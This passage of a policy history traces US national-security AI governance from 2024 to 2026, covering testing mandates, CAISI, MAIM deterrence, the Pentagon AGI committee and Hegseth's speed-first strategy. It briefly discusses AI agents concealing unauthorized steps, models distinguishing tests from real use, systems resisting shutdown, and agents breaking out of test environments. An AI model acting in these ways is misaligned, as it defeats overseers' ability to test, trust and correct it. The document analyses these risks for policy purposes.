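Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, made more telling criticisms, although he mostly agreed with the report. He thought it would not persuade an informed skeptic because it largely restated familiar arguments. He also thought its computing thresholds were too strict, and someone on the report's side replied that the numbers were only examples. The report attributed loss of control to failed alignment, but Mowshowitz noted that people might also hand over control willingly, one step at a time, because those who kept it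 would lose to competitors who didn't. Robert Work had raised the military version of this problem in 2016.

Three months after the Gladstone report, CNAS published *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers that defense officials could accept more easily. The primer argued that catastrophic risks were getting lost between the debates about bias in existing systems and human extinction. It traced these risks to new capabilities, technical safety problems, the way organizations build AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which people develop it.

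Defense officials already know how to handle most of the items on that list. Under this approach, a model with the wrong goal is one technical fault among several, and it becomes catastrophic when someone connects the model to something dangerous. The approach helps less with the case that most worried Harris and colleagues, in which a system gains access to something dangerous on its own.

### The 2024 memorandum

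Biden's order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed on October 24, 2024. It was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described it as the country's first strategy for both harnessing AI's power and managing its risks in national security.

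Much of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), as published by AGORA, treats AI as a race between countries. It warns that the United States risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it doesn't act with "responsible speed," and it directs agencies to attract foreign experts, plan large computing facilities and buy AI more quickly.

The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI also called for the government to test frontier models. It made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department center that later became CAISI, the main contact for AI companies, and divided the specialist testing among agencies.

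| Risk | Office | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | NSA's AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified testing within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly its nuclear security agency | Seek to develop rapid testing within 120 days and complete first evaluations within 180 |
| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Plan classified evaluations within 210 days; Energy to start a pilot project within 270 |
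| "System autonomy" | AI Safety Institute | Include it in voluntary, unclassified testing of new models |

System autonomy is listed with the weapons risks, but it is the only one for which no specialist security agency is responsible. Within 180 days the institute was to try to test at least two models, checking among other things whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the building of other models that could. The list of subjects for its guidance to developers named biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harassment, but not autonomy. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

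Loss of control therefore entered official documents together with misuse. The NSA already knew how to evaluate hacking tools, and the Energy Department's laboratories knew what a bomb designer would need to learn, so both could start work without accepting a new theory about machines.

The drafters may not have planned it that way. AI companies were already testing their models for weapons, hacking and autonomy together, and some drafters knew the companies well. Teddy Collins, who helped write the memorandum, had spent five years at DeepMind, Google's AI company. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a 2025 interview, Collins recalled that officials in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies tended to say AI would be a very big deal and might speed up some particular process by 30 percent within 18 months. Officials who thought that way probably did not ask for a clause on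 autonomy.

In that interview Danzig, who had warned in 2018 that the military would lose control of what it created, was more worried about delay. He said the Pentagon didn't need a wake-up call about AI, but it did need "to get out of bed." He doubted that AGI would arrive as a single event and thought officials were using the prospect as an excuse to wait.

Pairing loss of control with misuse also limited what the tests could find. A misuse test checks whether a model can do something dangerous when a person wants it to, and one clear success can settle that. Loss of control also depends on what a model does when nobody asks. Suppose an agent conceals an unauthorized step in one task out of 10,000. If testers run 1,000 tasks, their chance of catching it even once is

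1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or less than 10 percent. An agency that then runs a million tasks should expect about 100 concealed steps. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, and even that assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

The memorandum also omits loss of control from the risks of agencies' own use of AI, although it treats loss of control as a property to look for in a company's new model. It lists nine risks for agency heads to watch, including threats to physical safety, bias, poor performance and manipulation by foreign states. None of them is a system acting outside its operators' direction. The closest is that staff might rely on AI too much.

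### Prohibited uses and nuclear weapons

Biden set out prohibited uses in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to make final decisions on immigration status. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people supervising.

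The framework allowed other "high-impact" uses with safeguards. An agency had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance, and drop the system if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Agencies also had to assess AI they were already using (Breaking Defense, 2024). Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

One of the framework's high-impact uses comes close to describing loss of control. It covers malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behavior, or that spreads by itself. This category applied to the government's own cyberweapons, which the framework permitted with safeguards.

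The framework barred agencies from using AI with "the intent or purpose" of removing a human "in the loop" from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy. The memorandum's public text discusses nuclear weapons as something AI might help people build and has no rule about launching them.

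This wording is both wider and weaker than a ban on automating the deployment of nuclear weapons, which is how Stars and Stripes summarized it. It is wider because it covers "informing," so a person must stay involved in the critical steps that lead up to a decision, as well as in the launch. It is weaker because AI may work alongside that person. Someone who approves whatever the screen shows is still in the loop, as the Patriot crews were in 2003, and an agency that unintentionally fell into this habit would not clearly have broken the rule.

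On November 16, 2024, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The NSCAI had recommended seeking such a commitment from both China and Russia. The Lima statement covers the decision itself but not the warnings and analysis that feed into it, and it has no means of enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. Four months after the Lima meeting, SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that AI in nuclear forces had no dedicated system of governance.

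Few of the American rules from this period remain in force. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance," a phrase that appears to cover the framework too. The new memorandum's public text has no rule on nuclear use, although Trump also ordered a classified annex. Congress had separately declared, in the defense authorization act of December 2024, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Lima statement was a political commitment without legal force.

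The new memorandum is more explicit about the agencies' own systems than Biden's list of nine risks. It requires AI to be "controllable," meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, wrote with Nguyen in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that there was "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda.

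### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Three days after the Lima statement, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published its annual report. The report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It also called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon to give AI supplies its "DX" rating, which puts a program's orders ahead of others.

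Like Harris and colleagues, the commissioners assumed that AGI was achievable and would matter enormously for national security. But Harris and colleagues had concluded that the government should restrain American companies until they could control what they built, while the commissioners recommended that it help those companies build AGI first. The commissioners' recommendation did not mention whether anyone could control such a system. In the simple model of the race, they raised the value of winning and left out p, the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster.

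They also gave little evidence that Beijing was running a comparable program. The leading American companies were already trying to build AGI with billions of dollars of private money, so it was unclear what a government race would add apart from speed. The recommendation was advisory, and the defense authorization act that Congress passed the next month did not create the program.

The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. American leaders began it largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German effort was far behind, but the American project continued.

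## 2025: from AI safety to AI security in Washington

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Companies training the largest models no longer had to tell the government about their training runs, their security or their safety tests. Three days later he signed another order, which called for continued American dominance in AI and a plan to secure it. He left Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security in place for another sixteen months, so agencies kept some of their old instructions under the new policy.

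Vice President JD Vance gave the shift its best-known slogan at a summit in Paris on February 11. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, in a passage that Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes. He had come to talk about opportunity, and he added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He mainly objected to regulation, which he thought would protect established companies and paralyze a promising technology. The vocabulary was also changing outside the United States. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after Vance spoke.

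### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the center's new duties. Biden's memorandum, as published by AGORA, had set out the institute's duties eight months earlier.

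| Subject | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing, before and after release | Main government contact for voluntary testing and joint research |
| Dangers to test for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and others as appropriate | "Demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
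| Rights | Where appropriate, harm to privacy, free expression and fair treatment | Not listed |
| Guidance | How to test models and manage their risks, including harassment and impersonation | How to measure and improve security; help with voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI | No separate duty | Assess rivals' systems and the state of competition; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Receive their test results within 30 days | Develop methods and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
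| Reports | At least yearly to the president, on findings and on whether the test methods were adequate | Not listed |

The tests for hacking and weapons remained almost unchanged. The institute's earlier duties had covered loss of control under the words "system autonomy," which the new list omits. The word "demonstrable" also sets a standard of evidence. Testers can meet it by showing that a model finds a software flaw, but they have no way to demonstrate a large-scale loss of control before it happens.

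Still, the words "such as" leave the press release's list open, and a press release is not a full set of instructions. The memorandum's order to test for autonomy formally stood until June 2026, so CAISI's staff had grounds to continue that testing. The missing yearly report may be the larger loss, because it would have required someone to tell the president what the tests could not detect.

In September 2025, as part of its new work on foreign AI, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation found that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier for attackers to hijack. CAISI's role abroad also changed. The old institute had hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, but Lutnick told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign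 governments.

Observers disagreed about how much the US AI Safety Institute had changed beyond its name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and competition. MacKenzie's view that the mission continued is more accurate for misuse, while Carvao's view that priorities shifted is more accurate for loss of control.

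The government's next renaming changed only the label. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump's September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence" defined the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI. This made official documents harder to read, because AI companies use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses the best human minds, while an agency's memo on the risks of Super Intelligence could now concern a scheduling program.

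### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had requested from his advisers. They wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and had to win it as it had won the space race. They wanted a "try-first" culture in American industry, and regular comparisons of how fast American and rival security agencies were adopting AI.

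Lawyers at Steptoe noticed that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety". It still has a section on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and robustness, with a research program for DARPA to lead. The stated reason is that the military will struggle to use a model where lives are at stake if developers can't explain or predict its output. The National Security Commission on AI made much the same case for testing in 2021. Research on controlling AI thus remained in federal policy as a way to get AI adopted, and scientists worried about loss of control could apply for the funding without mentioning that concern.

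Another section of the plan warns that frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, "may pose novel national security risks in the near ..." (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to evaluate these models with their developers, since they might enable new cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. CAISI was also to help emergency response teams prepare for AI incidents.

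In the plan, the White House used the researchers' term "alignment" in a new way, asking CAISI to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points."

The plan's aims also conflict. Harris and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Trump's advisers encouraged companies to publish theirs, because open models might become world standards and would reflect American values. But anyone who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply, so a policy that helps the United States compete also makes misuse harder to prevent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group where MacKenzie works, found several policies in the plan that would increase oversight. Bullock was also enthusiastic but noted that their value would depend on later orders and on the agencies. The plan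 provided no funding, though the Pentagon had already committed some of its own money that month in contracts with four leading AI laboratories.

### Five hard problems and a deterrence plan

While the administration was dropping the word "safety," several writers were making arguments about powerful AI that didn't need it. In February 2025 RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. They contrasted AGI with the splitting of the atom in 1938, which soon showed physicists a path to a bomb. No such path to AGI is clear, so officials have to prepare for something that could come soon, late or never. Mitre and Predd expected it to raise five problems:

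- a "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that disables an opponent's forces in one blow
- a slower shift in power toward the countries that adopt AGI best
- people without expertise gaining the means to make weapons of mass destruction
- artificial entities with agency, which might pursue their objectives in unintended ways and resist being switched off
- instability, as states race for AGI or attack to stop a rival, even if AGI never arrives

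Loss of control is fourth on the list, alongside problems that defense planners already recognize. Mitre and Predd also warned that a policy that eases one problem can worsen another, so the list is useful for checking proposals. For example, publishing American models helps with the second problem but worsens the third, and a crash program to get the wonder weapon first would worsen the fifth.

That last objection is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the defense contractor Scale AI. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged Washington to hurry. Now he and his co-authors argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the attacks it was supposed to make unnecessary. They reasoned as follows:

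1. A state that built superintelligence first might use it to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of it. The rivals would be in danger either way.
2. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They can spy on it, corrupt its training runs through hacking, and as a last resort bomb its data centers or power plants.
3. Each state knows this and should expect any bid for dominance to fail, so each holds back.
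4. Governments can make the standoff steadier by watching each other's projects, spelling out what would provoke an attack, building large data centers away from cities and eventually agreeing to inspections.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that if any state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claimed that the term already roughly described the situation. It also recommended tighter control of chips and model weights, to keep powerful AI from terrorists, and more American chip factories and drones.

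Invented numbers show what the threat depends on. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's project led to domination or disaster, and puts the chance of that at p. Waiting has an expected cost of 100p. An attack that works half the time leaves a cost of 50p and brings retaliation that costs another 20. Attacking is better only if

100p > 50p + 20

or p is above 0.4. A government that puts the chance at 30 percent will wait, and its rival has little to fear. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the bar drops to about 0.22. Deterrence therefore works best between governments that already think superintelligence is close and dangerous, and in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing clearly thought so.

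Critics disputed several of the steps. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a determined country and warned that it could start a war. They also found the Cold War analogy misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, while this scheme requires a state to strike first at a research project whose progress it can only estimate. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic in *Refining MAIM* (2025), but he thought the proposed red line came too late, because states that wait until AI is rapidly improving itself may not notice or act in time.

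A defender can answer that the incentive to sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it, so governments had better manage it. That is a good argument for spying and for talking to rivals, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage. Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer, and Giella reports that by late 2026 he was making a broader case, finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement."

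Richard Danzig described a nearer danger in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), also for RAND. He argued that AI would soon find, exploit and repair software flaws so quickly that whoever used it first at scale would gain a large advantage. Being first matters because attackers and defenders can use the same tool. If a model finds a thousand flaws in a day and the owners take a month to install the fixes, an attacker who gets the model first has a month to exploit the flaws, while a defender who gets it first can fix them before anyone else knows about them.

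This argument does not depend on a theory of AGI, and it gave officials something they could do immediately. It is in tension with Danzig's own 2018 warning that militaries would lose control of what they created, because quickly adding AI to defensive networks creates new ways for them to fail. But waiting leaves existing security flaws open.

### The case that "AI safety" lowered military standards

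In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Vance could dismiss safety as hand-wringing because AI companies and "AI safety" organizations had changed what the word meant.

In engineering, safety means keeping a system from harming people, the environment or valuable assets, and it requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. Engineers can then write a safety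 case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

No such public decision exists for AI, and in Khlaaf and Myers West's account, technologists filled the gap. They began using "safety" to mean how well a model's goals match human ones, or what the model can do. They used "safety case" for arguments that a model would not cause a large catastrophe, without defining catastrophe or giving a probability. They used "red-teaming" for probing a model until it produced something harmful. None of these practices shows how often a system will fail at a given job.

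The race with China then became a reason to skip the question, since any delay could be presented as more dangerous than an untested system. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that companies are in effect deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and that the military may end up with systems that would have failed its older standards. They add that this would weaken the United States against China, because commercial models create new openings for sabotage.

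They give several examples. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It looked at general capabilities and then handed over to a unit for rapid experimentation, despite a warning from the Navy's chief information officer that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases." In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, a language the models handled poorly, so mistakes could affect the choice of targets. Another Israeli program estimated the number of civilians near a target from cellphone signals, which miss children without phones. By contrast, aviation regulators certify specific aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general.

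The traditional standard is more exacting. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale on which the lowest level allows a safety system to fail up to once in every 10 times it is needed, and the highest up to once in 10,000. If testers see no failures, they need 29 trials to be 95 percent confident that a system meets the lowest level, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. For the highest level, they need about 30,000. Every trial has to test the system on its actual job, so a model's score on exam questions doesn't count toward the total.

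Khlaaf and Myers West are right that general tests can't replace safety engineering, but their argument that fears of catastrophe lowered safety standards is less convincing. The Pentagon cut short the Osprey's tests before the crash in 2000 and adopted "calculated risk taking" for AI in 2018, well before those fears reached official documents. If the fears had been pushing standards down, standards should have recovered in 2025 once the administration stopped talking about them. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office in May. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that the race argument persisted after the fears that helped spread it had faded, but that would make the race the main cause.

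They also treat warnings of catastrophe and calls to race as a single position. Some people hold both, but Harris and colleagues wanted licenses and legal limits on training, which would have made approval harder, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed racing to build superintelligence. The paper's most outdated claim is that AI's ability to act autonomously is speculative. AI agents have now broken out of their test environments.

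There is also a better argument for capability tests than the arms race. A safety case covers one system doing one job, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever job its buyer had in mind. Biden's memorandum separated the two kinds of test. According to the text published by AGORA, the agency that wanted a system for the government's own national security uses was to evaluate it, not the AI Safety Institute. Traditional testing also assumes that a system will behave in service as it did in trials. That assumption may fail for a model that can distinguish tests from real use, and alignment researchers are the ones working on how to detect this.

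This defense holds only if agencies do their share of the testing. An understaffed office that has a company's favorable capability report will be tempted to treat the report as approval, as Khlaaf and Myers West feared.

### Section 1535

Eight days after the Action Plan came out, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks." In December, House and Senate negotiators put a revised version in the annual defense bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The provision became law on December 18 as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering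 Committee")* (2025).

| Duty | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | None | Write a policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, and on reducing its risks |
| Forecasts | Follow technologies that could lead to AGI | The same, over several time horizons |
| Rivals | Assess their progress toward AGI | Assess their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
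| Military effects | Study what AGI could do for the Pentagon | Study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders |
| Strategy | Plan to adopt AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails and new ways to pay, such as loan guarantees | Plan to adopt, govern and oversee advanced AI, with technical guardrails too; assess people's ability to override it |
| Defense | Prepare against rivals' AGI | Prepare against rivals' advanced AI, including AGI |

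The negotiators dropped "general" from the committee's name and left AGI undefined, though the term appears throughout the section. The committee still can't put off its work by arguing that AGI has not arrived, because its first duty covers anything better than the best existing AI.

Lawmakers also added provisions on human control, which Rounds's bill had not mentioned. The committee must propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making," though only "to the extent practical," and must examine whether people could override AI through technical or other means. The word "appropriate" is as vague here as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Congress framed the issue as one of command, asking whether officers would have working controls but not what to do about a system that evades them.

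The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, which also includes the services' second-ranking officers and the Pentagon's chief budget official. These officials can shift funding, but only one of the posts named in the law, the head of the AI office, is mainly about AI, and the law doesn't require the committee to include outside scientists.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana treated the committee as a way to study China. In a letter to Hegseth, published in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he recalled that DeepSeek had caught much of the security community by surprise. He then suggested six subjects for the committee:

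- how far Chinese developers have come, and how well the United States can measure the gap
- how Chinese scientists and officials think about AGI and its risks
- whether AI could start rapidly improving AI, and whether that would give one side a lasting lead
- how Chinese companies' security practices compare with American ones
- how China might sabotage or poison American AI development
- how to detect AI projects in secret data centers, from signs such as power use, cooling and shipments of chips

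Only two of the committee's six legal duties are mainly about rivals. Banks's third question, on AI improving itself, shows most clearly what this reading leaves out. He asked who would be ahead, while people who fear loss of control worry that developers may no longer understand or direct the result. Some of his questions would still serve other purposes, because a government can't deter a secret project, or verify compliance with a treaty against one, unless it can find the data center.

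Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. On March 3, Banks was still writing about the Pentagon's "plans for the Committee" and asked for a briefing within 60 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced publicly that the committee exists. Cameron Stanley, who then ran the Pentagon's AI office and would have been a member, testified to a House subcommittee six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described AI projects at length but did not mention the committee. The omission is weak evidence that the committee had not been set up, because the deputy secretary was responsible for it and Stanley was there to present his own office's work.

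In June Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed also giving Stanley's office the job of preparing for AGI. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), doesn't mention the steering committee. He proposed war games on AGI crises, an assessment of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself, and a system for classifying AI by abilities including "model autonomy" and "strategic deception." Generals and admirals would also study AI alignment and control. The steering committee's own report is due on January 31, 2027, though there may be no committee to write it. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part.

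## 2026: the Pentagon puts speed first

Three weeks after Congress told the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in a six-page memo dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and told senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting" projects, whose leaders had to report progress every month and have something for users to try within six months. One of them, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, at all classification levels. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) He also wanted the newest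 models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth did not define "alignment." If he used the term as AI researchers do, he was telling commanders to accept systems that sometimes do something other than what their users intend.

In Pentagon staff work, though, alignment usually means that offices agree and their plans fit together. Hegseth uses the word this way elsewhere in the memo, describing the strategy as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and ordering the AI office to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. Read this way, the sentence is a familiar complaint about waiting for everyone to sign off. A political meaning is also possible, since the memo bans models with "ideological 'tuning,'" but Hegseth presents such tuning as a fault to remove rather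 than a risk to accept.

The sentence appears in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, but that context doesn't settle its meaning. In practice, the first two readings have much the same effect, because officials would stop waiting for other offices to agree, including those that test the systems. The larger problem is that Hegseth made a single comparison of the two risks for all uses of AI. Failure has very different consequences in a model that drafts emails and one that recommends targets, and he didn't estimate them for either.

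### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. Others included contracting rules, limits on data sharing, and authorizations to operate, which are the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network. In a speech three days later, he said the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

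To remove them, he told the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to more senior officials.

| Requirement | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|
| Internal rules on testing, certification and security approval | Yes, except where they carry out a law |
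| The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI | Apparently, since they are policy |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Unclear; the directive lets the deputy secretary waive the review in urgent cases, but not the legal review |
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | No, an act of Congress requires it |
| Standards and tests for AI models under section 1533 of the 2026 defense act | No, though the Pentagon decides much of their content |
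| Presidential orders and treaties | No; they aren't statutes, but an under secretary can't set them aside |

The statutes protect some tests much better than others. Congress wrote the operational testing law for large weapons programs such as fighter jets, and a commercial chatbot subscription is usually not one. The board could therefore waive most of the checks on the technology that Hegseth most wanted to spread. Michael also oversees the AI office, so he is responsible for both speeding up the projects and waiving the rules that slow them down.

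### What the strategy left out

The public text of the memo does not mention the ethical principles, Directive 3000.09 or human judgment over the use of force, though a classified annex may. The 2018 strategy made "military ethics and AI safety" one of its main themes, and the Pentagon's 2023 strategy put responsible AI at the top of a pyramid of goals. In the 2026 memo, "Responsible AI" remains as part of a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," above a paragraph on ideology and suppliers' usage limits.

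The directive stayed in force even though the strategy left it out. But Hegseth told the AI office to measure how quickly projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions, and did not ask it to count failures. Usage and mission effects would largely determine which capabilities kept their funding.

Some of the missing language returned in the president's June memorandum on AI and national security, which requires that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," as quoted in FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. A commentary in Small Wars Journal predicted that Directive 3000.09 would be revised within 90 days, and that the revision might relax the requirement for human judgment in lower-risk uses while keeping people involved in lethal ones.

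### The case for speed, and the problem of assurance

Michael argued that the Pentagon had used too little AI for years and now had to bring it into the whole workforce quickly, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). His argument has considerable merit. A model that passes an eighteen-month review is obsolete by the time it arrives, and it may well be less reliable than its successor. People also find faults by using software, often ones no tester would have thought of. The Pentagon can move fast when it wants to. One official said it had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release, as reported in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

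Years before Hegseth made this kind of argument, the CNAS analyst Paul Scharre warned that believing in a race would lead militaries to cut their testing. His concern was assurance, the justified confidence that a system will perform as required. A commander can't safely rely on a new model without knowing when it will fail, however early it arrives. Under this objection, militaries can still adopt AI quickly, provided that they speed up testing too.

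That would be hard to do within the 30-day target. A team that could run and judge 20 realistic tasks a day would complete 600 in that time. Even if it saw no failures, it could be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate was below about 0.5 percent.

If each of GenAI.mil's three million potential users gave the model one task a day, a failure rate of 0.5 percent would mean 15,000 failures daily. Automated tests allow far more trials, but they are less like the real work, and testers have to gather much of the evidence again for the next model.

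This may be acceptable for office work, where someone who spots a mistake in a draft has lost a few minutes and the developers learn something. Hegseth's case is much weaker for Agent Network, where the first failure anyone notices could be a strike on the wrong people.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that suppliers' terms could not restrict lawful military uses of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already resisting such language.

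In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time.

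In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Senior officials told The New York Times that the company had started with 25 pages of restrictions.

The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits much of what Anthropic was refusing. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. Agencies can also buy large amounts of personal data that they would need a warrant to collect directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the proposed limits reflected how the models behave, including their "edge cases,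 and failure modes."

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable," but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He also said Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The comparison works better against the limit on surveillance than against the refusal on autonomous weapons. The surveillance limit restricted the customer's policy, and Raytheon sets nothing like it. But a missile maker does tell its customer the conditions in which the missile works, which is close to what Amodei was saying about autonomous weapons.

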